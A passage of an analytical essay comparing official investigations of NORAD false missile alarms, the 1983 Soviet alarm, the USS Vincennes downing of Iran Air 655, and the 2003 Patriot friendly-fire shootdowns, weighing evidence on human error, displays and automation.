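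Hart and Goldwater state flatly that a faulty chip was responsible. Four laboratories and contractors examined tarnish on the chip's pins and ruled it out as the cause, and one of them, Ford Aerospace, concluded that the chip itself was responsible. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again. The diagnosis is still probably right, because an intermittent fault can easily disappear during testing and all three events had occurred with the same computer configuration.

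### The two reviews

On 20 June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Hart visited the Pentagon command centre and NORAD, while committee staff visited SAC and interviewed defence officials. The second review, *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), was an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO). GAO worked mainly at NORAD's headquarters, using documents from its three earlier reviews and NORAD's answers to written questions. It checked its data against the Senate and Air Force reports. Neither review describes any independent equipment tests, so both relied on NORAD and its contractors to explain the technical cause.

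Hart and Goldwater argued that the "total system worked properly" because officers caught the electronic errors, and that more false alerts were bound to come. GAO accepted that sensors would sometimes be fooled, but classed the November and June failures as preventable, blaming faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. GAO's diagnosis is the more useful one for the June alarms. Chips will always fail occasionally, but a single wrong digit could look like an attack only because NORAD tested its lines with blank attack warnings and did not check its outgoing messages for errors.

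NORAD's main changes followed from this:

- It replaced the blank attack warnings with ordinary line-test messages.
- New software traced each message through its preparation to confirm that the output matched the input.
- NORAD added a check number to its messages. The sender calculates it from the contents and the receiver repeats the calculation, so a mismatch reveals damage on the way.
- A new display showed NORAD's staff what the other posts were receiving, and an alarm sounded if a real warning message went out.
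- SAC would no longer send crews to their aircraft on any indication at all. According to Budura, it would wait until NORAD reported medium or high confidence, or until missiles appeared in the data that came directly from the sensors.

NORAD also got its separate test centre, in Colorado Springs, at a cost of $16 million. Officials approved the project in less than two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18. Even so, GAO reported in 1985 that false events had not stopped.

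The two reviews differed on procurement. Hart and Goldwater complained that NORAD had to buy computers under the same rules as a payroll office. They wanted an exemption because a typical upgrade took five to seven years, by which time the equipment was usually obsolete. They did not say that the rules had caused the false alarms, although the congressman who requested the audit read them that way. GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused either the alarms or the delays to the 427M. According to NORAD's figures, choosing and ordering the computers had taken the normal 34 months, but getting them into full service was going to take another 121 months, against a typical 30. GAO blamed divided management, with eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices, and a 1970 order to use standard military computers that were too weak for the job. GAO's case is stronger because it compares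 the length of each stage with the typical length.

GAO wrote that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", while Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war. The memos support the senators on American decisions, because they record no proposal to retaliate, and starting bomber engines was a precaution against losing the aircraft on the ground. The diplomatic risk was greater. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The response in November had given Brown "considerable reassurance", but by June he called the situation "very serious" and worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

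### Why officers caught the errors

Both errors entered the system downstream of the sensors. In November 1979 false data reached the warning display, and in June 1980 a faulty chip corrupted messages leaving NORAD. The direct feeds from the satellites and radars bypassed both faults, so officers could check the warnings against independent data.

The content of the warnings made them much easier to recognize as false in June than in November. The June missile counts changed erratically, differed between command posts and followed no sequence that a real attack would produce. The November data came from a scenario written to resemble an attack, which is probably why NORAD's staff could not dismiss it immediately. A fault that sent the same believable number to every post would have been harder to spot than the June fault.

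An alarm on 3 October 1979 was more difficult because the sensor itself was wrong. A West Coast radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) reported that the radar rated the launch as high confidence and predicted an impact 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the rules, the Pentagon duty officer should have brought Brzezinski, Brown and the country's top general into the call. The officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track. Waiting was a tolerable risk because there was only one missile, apparently headed for the sea. The predicted time of impact then passed.

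The same checks might not have worked in worse conditions. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that arrived while they were still looking for the source of stray data, but did not answer the question. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

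### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

A Soviet false alarm did come at such a time, at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellite system, which had entered service only nine months earlier. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, recounts that a computer reported one missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The alarm went automatically to higher headquarters. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but could not see the launches in the satellite's pictures. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false.

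Petrov later said he doubted the alarm because a surprise attack seemed unlikely even then, a real one would not consist of a handful of missiles, and the new system was not yet trustworthy. The American officers had similarly reasoned that the attacks shown in their warnings were implausible, but Petrov was less able to check his warning against other evidence. The pictures came from the same satellite system as the alarm, and Soviet radars could not detect missiles until much later in their flight.

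The evidence is also much thinner. A high-level commission investigated and reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. No full official report is public, so the account of events in the control room rests largely on interviews Petrov gave years later. Outsiders cannot check it against recordings, as they could for a NORAD alarm.

Podvig thinks the many retellings that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war somewhat exaggerate the danger. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly often, and there is no sign that it was preparing to act on this one. At most, it would probably have sought a "preliminary command" from the political leadership, which would have made it possible to transmit a launch order but was not itself an order to launch. Soviet procedure was then to wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on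 Soviet territory. This account of how the system was meant to work is persuasive, but almost no documents show what senior officers thought that night.

The Soviet Union had already had a false alarm similar to NORAD's in November. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East, without telling headquarters, ran the live computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official. The simulation showed missiles coming from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

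## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes, in the Persian Gulf, fired missiles that destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly tracked the airliner as a climbing aircraft with a civil transponder code, but the crew came to believe that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. This was almost the opposite of what happened at NORAD, where computers produced false warnings and officers caught them by checking other data.

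Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the command investigation. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), reconstructs the engagement from the ship's recordings and testimony. The Pentagon released a censored version that August, and a fuller text has since become public.

### Seven minutes

Iran and Iraq were at war, and both attacked merchant ships in the Gulf, where the US Navy escorted tankers. After Iraq mistakenly struck the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, American captains received new rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. In late June 1988 Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport. Intelligence reports also warned of an attack over the 4 July holiday weekend.

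On the morning of 3 July, the crew of the Vincennes's helicopter reported that Iranian gunboats had fired at them. The cruiser and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, headed for the boats and opened fire at 06:43 GMT. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, and the Vincennes's radar picked it up at once.

| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded height (feet) | Event |
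|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the airliner; an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | First radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military IFF reply and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells its headquarters that it intends to fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of a descent begin late in this minute |
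| 06:54:05 | 12 | 12,400 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits the airliner |

The captain, Will Rogers, was fighting the gunboats throughout. One of the ship's two main guns jammed at 06:50, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, where Rogers and his team ran the battle.

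Fogarty estimated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Rogers let it pass the 20-mile mark because the ship had detected no fighter radar from it, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off. He had to decide before the aircraft got too close, because Iran's Maverick missiles had a range of up to 13 nautical miles and the ship's own defences became less effective against targets closer than 10.

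The Vincennes and the frigate USS Sides broadcast nine warnings. Five went out on a military distress frequency that airliners do not use. A pilot would have found it hard to tell that the four on the civil distress frequency were meant for him, because most were addressed to an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft. Only the last, from the Sides, included the airliner's transponder code. The investigators thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civil distress frequency, since he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centres. The Vincennes kept its only radio for civil frequencies on the distress channel, so its crew could not hear his routine position report at about 06:54.

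### The F-14 label

Civil and military transponders both answer IFF challenges in Mode III, but only military ones use Mode II. Flight 655 answered in Mode III with the code 6760 from take-off until the missile hit. At about 06:50, the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced this over an internal voice circuit, and another operator labeled the track "F-14".

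The reply probably came from a different aircraft. The supervisor's IFF display showed replies from a chosen band of distances, called the range gate. Selecting a track set the gate at that track's distance, but the operator then had to move the gate by hand to follow the track. According to the data analysis, the supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew on towards the ship while the gate stayed over the airport. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered the challenge, and its reply would have appeared on the display as if it belonged to the selected track.

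A ship 47 miles away would not normally receive a signal from a transponder on the ground, because the Earth's curve blocks it. That morning, however, a layer of air near the surface was bending radio waves along the sea, an effect called ducting. The explanation fits the console settings and the weather, but nobody identified the aircraft that replied. The main computer kept only IFF replies that it had matched to a track, and it held no Mode II reply for Flight 655. The evidence for the stray reply therefore comes from the operators who remembered seeing it.

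The tactical information coordinator challenged the aircraft again after the first report and received only Mode III. He still believed it was an F-14, partly because that was plausible. Local orders required crews to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. On each of the previous two days, F-14s from Bandar Abbas had flown a patrol that began at 07:00 GMT. The aircraft took off at 06:47, which was 27 minutes after the airliner's scheduled departure and 13 minutes before the time the patrols had begun. In the month before, American ships in the area had challenged aircraft 150 times, and only two of the challenges were to airliners.

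At about 06:51 an officer who saw the aircraft climbing jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. Two operators on the Sides judged that it was an airliner and remembered telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it.

### Where the height was displayed

Rogers and his senior officers worked from four large screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed each track's position, course and speed, with a label of up to 24 characters, but could not show its current height. To get the height, an operator had to select the track and read a text display on a console. The large screens therefore showed the mistaken "F-14" label without showing the climb that cast doubt on it.

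Rogers did not usually read the text display because he thought his operators were better trained to read it. For the air picture he depended on an adviser seated beside him, who had a text display but did not use it to check reports that the aircraft was descending. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", the adviser testified. The crew trusted one another's reports over correct data from the machine, which is close to the reverse of automation bias.

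Before the ship reached the Gulf, Rogers had also weakened the team's checks by moving responsibility for the air picture from the anti-air warfare coordinator to the adviser, who had to talk to headquarters by radio as well. On 3 July the coordinator was an officer who had not finished qualifying for the post. Fogarty concluded that Rogers's change left the coordinator as little more than a console operator and made it harder for the adviser to judge the aircraft independently.

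### Tapes against testimony

General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, ordered the investigation on the day of the shootdown. Fogarty was the director of plans and policy on Crist's staff. The investigation team reached Bahrain on 5 July, began interviews aboard the ships the next day, held hearings from 13 to 19 July and reported on 28 July.

A courier took the Vincennes's magnetic tapes to the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, which signed for them on 6 July. Analysts there copied them with almost no loss of data. The tapes recorded the airliner's position, speed and height throughout the flight, as well as the buttons operators pressed on most of the consoles.

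Those button presses show how confused the final two minutes were. One operator asked more than 20 times for a radar to guide the missiles, but the requests failed because the anti-air warfare coordinator had not completed the authorisation. The coordinator kept pressing "engage" or "assign" when the computer was prompting for a choice of weapon, and did not press the correct button until three seconds after Rogers had turned the key.

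The team then placed the testimony on the timeline from the tapes. The heights that witnesses remembered differed widely from the recorded ones:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Height on the tapes (feet) | Height a witness recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 | 10,000 and falling |
| 8 (missile hit) | 13,500 | 7,000 |

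The altitudes that witnesses recalled are too high for the early part of the flight and too low for the later part, so together they describe a dive that never happened. Several witnesses remembered 7,800 feet, and one said he could not get the figure out of his mind. The investigators found that the airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. At least one witness had apparently remembered a real reading as earlier than it was.

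The ship's first official reports included the same figure, describing an aircraft at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, similarly told the public at first that the plane was diving, travelling at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its usual air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his statements with the investigation's findings that the plane was climbing, flying more slowly than he had said and inside the corridor.

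Analysts could not recover from the recordings what Rogers, the adviser or the tactical action officer had selected at their positions. The ship taped its radio circuits, but the list of taped circuits omits the internal one that carried most of the talk of an F-14 and a descent. The wording and timing of those reports are therefore known largely from memory. Iran held the wreckage, and the team never obtained the flight recorder. The team also had no data tapes from other ships, although witnesses on the Sides confirmed that the airliner was climbing.

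### Three explanations for the reported descent

Fogarty asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's medical corps to explain why the testimony conflicted with the tapes. They arrived after the hearings had closed. Drawing on their advice, Fogarty suggested that the tactical information coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfilment", meaning that once he was convinced the aircraft was an attacking F-14, he unconsciously distorted new information to fit that belief.

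Several facts are consistent with this. The coordinator dismissed the second IFF challenge, and his console should have shown the height rising while he reported it falling. He was also agitated, and broke into the voice circuit at every chance because he feared that others were forgetting the aircraft. But the hypothesis was a judgement made afterwards, and no test could have distinguished it from an ordinary mistake. The report says only that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role". Three other crew members also reported a descent, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that view independently, so their reports do not necessarily confirm the hypothesis or require a shared delusion. One man who remembered hearing of a drop in height had a console with no height display.

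Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator confused distance with height, or called out distances that listeners took for heights. The testimony favours this. The coordinator remembered giving a report every mile from 11 miles in, and placed the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. Crist described the coordinator's reports as showing a loss of 1,000 feet per mile. Someone who misread the distance as thousands of feet would report the same descent, because 11, 10 and 9 miles would become 11,000, 10,000 and 9,000 feet. The two explanations could both be true, since a person who expects a dive is less likely to notice such a mistake.

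The third explanation came later and concerns track numbers. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while the Sides had numbered it 4131. When the two ships compared tracks over their datalink, the Vincennes's computer adopted the Sides's number. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says that Rogers then asked about 4474, and that someone answered that it was descending at 450 knots. The answer was correct, but by then 4474 belonged to a US Navy jet far away.

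The investigators' timeline supports part of this account. At 06:51 a British destroyer, HMS Manchester, used the number 4474 on the datalink for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles to the south-east. The censored 1988 version omits this entry. A minute later an operator on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds, while that aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots in the ship's first report. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the datalink only because no second aircraft had used the number 4131, but that does not rule out a mix-up caused by the reuse of 4474.

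The timing is less favourable to this explanation. The system dropped 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator selected it, which was 06:53:45 at the latest. The investigators estimated that the heights reaching Rogers were correct until about then. The jet was at 11,900 feet when the operator selected it, and the timeline has no entry showing it descending. The confusion could account for the speed of 445 knots, and perhaps for the descent that some operators recalled beginning 20 to 25 miles out. It explains the final reports less well than a confusion of height with distance does.

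### The report and its two endorsements

Two senior officers reviewed the report before it reached the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci. All three reviewers, Fogarty included, defended Rogers, a verdict opposite to the one that investigators later reached on the captain of USS Gettysburg. They disagreed about the errors around him:

| | Fogarty, 28 July | Crist, 5 August | Crowe, 18 August |
|---|---|---|---|
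| Report of a descent | Could have influenced the decision | May have been pivotal | Unlikely to have settled it |
| The crew | No negligence; no discipline | Criticised the adviser and censured an officer | Errors, but none culpable |
| Iran | Shares responsibility | Offered no separate opinion | Bears the principal responsibility |

Crist was hardest on the adviser, who had told Rogers as a fact that the aircraft was diving at the ship. A glance at his text display would have shown the adviser that it was climbing. Crist rejected Fogarty's recommendation against any disciplinary or administrative action and issued a letter of censure meant to instruct an officer, not to punish. The published text removes the recipient's name. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* named a Commander Lustig as the officer faulted for not adequately verifying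 the information he passed to the captain.

In his endorsement, bound with Fogarty's report, Crowe recommended withdrawing the censure. He argued that the officer's conduct was not culpable. He also argued that a letter of this kind is supposed to be private and leave a career unharmed, which the publicity had made impossible. Carlucci had the censure withdrawn on 19 August.

Crowe argued that no single error was decisive. Without the F-14 label, he reasoned, Rogers would still have had to treat the aircraft as an assumed enemy. Without the Mode II reply, it could still have been an attacker using a civil code or none at all, as Iranian fighters had done in April. Even if the crew had reported its altitude correctly, an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away would have been low enough to attack.

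Each argument is reasonable, but together they do not show that the errors made no difference. Crowe considered the effect of correcting one error while leaving the others in place. If all of them had been corrected, Rogers would have known that the aircraft was climbing steadily inside an air corridor, with a civil code and no sign of a fighter's radar. It would still have been flying towards him and ignoring his warnings. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data, and called height one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

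Rogers's own behaviour is a partial test of whether the descent report mattered. At 20 miles he already knew that the aircraft had been labelled an F-14 and had not answered warnings, but he held fire. He fired little more than a minute later, after the aircraft had come within the range of a Maverick missile and he had heard that it was descending. Because both happened at almost the same time, nobody can separate their effects. Crist's "may have been pivotal" fits that uncertainty better than Crowe's view that the descent report was unlikely to matter.

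David Carlson, captain of the Sides, heard the Vincennes report an F-14, but he saw the aircraft climb, detected no fighter radar, and judged that it was no threat. The U.S. Naval Institute's *vincennes case study* also records that the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft. The comparison between the two ships is imperfect because Carlson was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for his ship. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that the Vincennes's Aegis radar gave its crew a better picture than his own.

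Crowe was right that Rogers had very little time. The first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, and hindsight bias makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. But Crowe also recommended that the adviser or the anti-air warfare coordinator confirm such reports in future, particularly when a captain is about to fire. That recommendation makes sense only if a false report at that moment can affect the decision.

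### The ship's position and the ICAO inquiry

The fuller text of the report includes the finding that the Vincennes "entered the territorial waters of Iran during the engagement". The version released to the public in 1988 has empty brackets in its place. Two of the ship's radio warnings to the airliner had described the cruiser as operating in international waters. Crowe acknowledged on American television in 1992 that the ship was in Iranian waters when it fired.

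The omission matters for judging the captain's conduct and the Pentagon's candour. American ships could pursue an attacker into Iranian waters only while it still posed an imminent threat. Fogarty accepted Rogers's account that he had been ready to break off until the boats turned towards him, and concluded that Rogers had applied the rules correctly. But the report shows the two American ships heading for the boats at high speed before any of the boats turned. When Rogers asked for permission to fire, his superiors first had him verify that the boats were not leaving.

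This weakens another part of Crowe's argument. He listed the gun battle first among the problems that Rogers "could not control or discount". The boats may well have fired at the helicopter first, as its crew reported, but Rogers helped make the decisions to approach them and open fire. The battle then took most of his attention. Investigators who first asked whether the ship needed to be there might have judged the last seven minutes differently. Fogarty examined the surface action but concentrated on what Rogers knew when he turned the firing key.

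The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, held a separate fact-finding inquiry. ICAO was outside the command that had fired, unlike Fogarty, but it depended on both governments for evidence. Iran gave ICAO a technical report. Fogarty's team also used this report to confirm the airliner's transponder code and departure. In March 1989 ICAO's governing council deplored the shootdown and attributed it to errors in identifying the aircraft, without condemning the United States. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice that year, and the two governments settled it in 1996.

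### Displays and decisions under stress

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing height on the large screens and find a way to make the IFF range gate follow the selected track. Crowe suggested adding the words "ascending" or "descending", and asked for wider work on the displays after he and Carlucci watched a partial reconstruction at an Aegis training site. They thought a captain needed a way to pick out crucial information without looking back and forth between screens. Other proposals dealt with training. For example, some target drones in missile exercises could fly like airliners and use civil codes, so that crews would practise holding fire as well as shooting.

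Crist ordered a correction to the rule that treated every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. He and Fogarty also wanted research on how stress affects the crews of complex warships. In response, two Navy research centres, in San Diego and Orlando, jointly ran a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). The San Diego partner, the Naval Ocean Systems Center, described a plan for the first experiment in which researchers would set performance standards, choose how to measure people against them, and run experiments to collect the data. The later stages had to wait for preliminary results.

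*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, by Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, describes an experimental decision aid designed to apply recent theories of decision-making. Its six display modules combined raw figures into forms that officers could use directly. One plotted a track's height and distance over time, so that officers could see a climb at a glance. Another set out the evidence for and against each possible identification of a track, which could help a crew that had settled on "F-14" too early.

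The other line of work was training, and Johnston and Paris list three methods that improved performance in experiments. Stress exposure training teaches people what stress does to them and has them practise under increasing pressure. Team leader training helps leaders review their team's work and correct its mistakes. Critical thinking training teaches officers to look for evidence that conflicts with their current explanation. Smith reports that training and decision aids each showed benefits in the first seven years, and that researchers spent the last two years testing them together.

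These results support the recommendations on displays and training, but better performance in a simulated battle does not show that crews at sea would mistake fewer airliners for fighters. The evidence on stress is less clear. In one experiment with tactical teams, training significantly changed their performance, but the level of stress had no conclusive effect. The stress may have been too mild, since people in a simulator know their lives are not at risk.

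## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns in Iraq, 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing all three airmen aboard. Between the two shootdowns, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. In both Patriot shootdowns, the crew believed a software report of an incoming missile, whereas on the Vincennes the computer had correctly tracked an aircraft that the crew misjudged.

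The coalition deployed up to 40 American Patriot batteries and 22 from four allied countries to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, reported that the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. A friendly jet was therefore in danger mainly when the software misclassified it as a missile. Hawley and colleagues note that crews engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode, with an operator monitoring.

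### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (22 March in London), Tornado ZG710 was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It was at 17,938 feet and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery challenged the track by IFF and got no reply. The crew fired, and the missile killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams instantly.

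The findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its limits for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a jet descending towards its base fell within them. The board argued that the limits should have matched the known threat from Iraq. Narrower limits might have missed a weapon that nobody knew Iraq had, but the broad ones endangered any friendly aircraft that descended towards a battery without a working transponder.

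The Tornado was probably such an aircraft. Its encrypted IFF, Mode 4, passed a check on the ground before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. The navigator had checked the switches, and the board concluded that he had not turned the system off. There were procedures for returning with a failed IFF, but the crew could have used them only if they knew about the failure.

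The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board counted the missing codes as another contributory factor. They could have contributed only if the Tornado's fault had left Mode 1 working, because a transponder without power cannot answer in any mode.

The Patriot crew also had little other information, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They reached their battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had the voice and data links. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The Tornado's crew had followed the published speeds and heights for the return to base, but the planners who wrote those procedures had not accounted for where the Patriot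 batteries were and where they could fire.

The crew could fire, wait, or try to ask someone. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the board found that the software was likely to reclassify the track once its flight path changed. But a real missile could have destroyed the crew's radar and killed them while they waited, and the Army had trained them to engage early.

Accounts differ widely on how much time the crew had. The board put it at about one minute, while Hawley wrote in 2007 that it was less than ten seconds. Neither explains how the time was measured. The board may have counted from an earlier point, such as when the track first appeared, and Hawley from when the crew had to commit. A minute might have been long enough to call through the neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds the crew could do little but accept or reject the label on the screen.

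### The F-16

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. According to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the battery's radar but hurt nobody. Another Patriot battery had mistaken the Tornado for this kind of missile.

The Defense Science Board wrote that the target was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* described the lock as preparation for firing a missile. A radar lock does not prove that the crew meant to shoot, but the pilot could not safely wait to find out. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that "more than a few" other aircrews had to manoeuvre hard, drop radar decoys and call controllers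 to get a Patriot battery to break its lock.

### The Hornet

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. Hawley explains that they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but would fire only after someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two Hornets were flying south after bombing targets around Baghdad. According to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, an E-3 radar aircraft was tracking them and reporting them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them but labelled them "unknown", which suggests that it had accepted no IFF reply from them. The software failed to link its own tracks to the friendly ones from the E-3. It then reported a ballistic missile heading for the area that the batteries near Karbala were defending.

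The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the next moments using a summary that US Central Command released. One battery reported a missile to the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected it and concluded that a missile was heading for its own position. According to the summary, operators at all three posts became "increasingly confident". But the two batteries used the same type of radar, and the command centre had received the first battery's report before making its own judgement, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than three independent observations would have been.

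The battalion's tactical director then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot under pressure. The missile destroyed one Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

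According to the Central Command summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. CNA supports Hawley's version, in which an operator switched the units to an operating state and the system fired by itself a few seconds later. If that is right, nobody at the battalion consciously decided to fire. Commanders had added a human check after the first shootdown, but it failed because the person making the check misunderstood what the order would do.

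The sources also disagree about what the radar had detected. Central Command, the Defense Science Board and CNA all say the system mistook the Hornet for a missile, and Hawley wrote the same in 2007. In 2017 he said instead that electromagnetic interference had created a track where there was no object. In this account, the interceptor turned on its own seeker as it neared the supposed target, found no missile and homed in on the Hornet, which was "in the wrong place at the wrong time". Hawley had read the classified inquiry documents, but the public evidence is not enough to settle the question.

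If the software mislabelled the jet, linking the track to the E-3's report could have corrected the label and prevented the shootdown. If the track was a phantom, the Hornet could have answered every IFF challenge without clearing the track, because there was no transponder at the position the radar reported.

The tactical director had safer options, such as leaving the launchers on standby, taking the batteries out of automatic mode first, or aborting the missile in flight. CNA says the operator gave the order without examining the track data and had not been monitoring the available information, which included the aircraft's friendly identification. An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand from a general for failing to abort, because it believed there was enough evidence to do so after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, because the crew had done what the Army trained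 them to do. The evidence existed, according to CNA, but it is much less certain that anyone could have found and understood it during the missile's short flight.

### What each review examined

| Review | Evidence it used | Main explanation | Response it favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF board (Tornado) | Wreckage, flight recorder, British and American statements | Eight contributory factors, British and American | Better IFF checks and warnings; closer airspace planning |
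| US Central Command (both jets) | US military investigations | Tornado: failed transponder. Hornet: three posts made the same mistake | No discipline |
| US Army board (both jets) | Classified report | Crews trained to too low a standard | More expert crews; a reprimand |
| Defense Science Board | Briefings, August 2003 to April 2004 | Poor IFF, poor data sharing, too much automation | More operator control |
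| Hawley's team | Inquiry documents, interviews, observed training | Automation that outgrew its operators | New operator roles; more expert crews |

Britain and the United States released their findings on the Tornado on the same day, 14 May 2004, with different emphases. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports Central Command's conclusions that a failure in the Tornado's transponder led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who announced the British findings to Parliament, also mentioned the transponder but said that no single cause was to blame.

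The British explanation is more convincing. A missing reply was one of the conditions for the anti-radiation label, so the transponder fault was probably necessary for the shootdown. But the jet also had to match the flight profile, and the crew had to fire before the track changed. The RAF board also criticised its own side, including the instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF, which it called misleading. It had no authority over the Patriot force, so it could only ask that the American investigators receive its full report and that British liaison officers follow up what the United States did.

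The public waited more than 20 months for the findings on the Hornet shootdown, which a spokeswoman announced in December 2004. General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of the findings, but the spokeswoman did not know its outcome. She said that no disciplinary action was warranted. The published summary did not explain how the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile, which was the main thing another Patriot crew would have needed to know.

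The Army board's report remains classified, and its conclusions are known mainly from Hawley's quotations. It criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement, and concluded that crews with so little preparation should not be operating such a deadly weapon. These are criticisms of the Army more than of the crews, so they seem somewhat inconsistent with the recommendation to reprimand one of the crews.

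The Defense Science Board asked more broadly whether the Army could build the lessons of the war into Patriot and its planned successor. The board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable success. The board acknowledged that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of friendly fire, but it identified three weaknesses. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The links and software needed to match tracks from different systems were "simply not there". Finally, the Army had trained operators to trust a largely automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks, but nearly everything in the sky during this war was friendly.

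### From "undisciplined automation" to unwarranted trust

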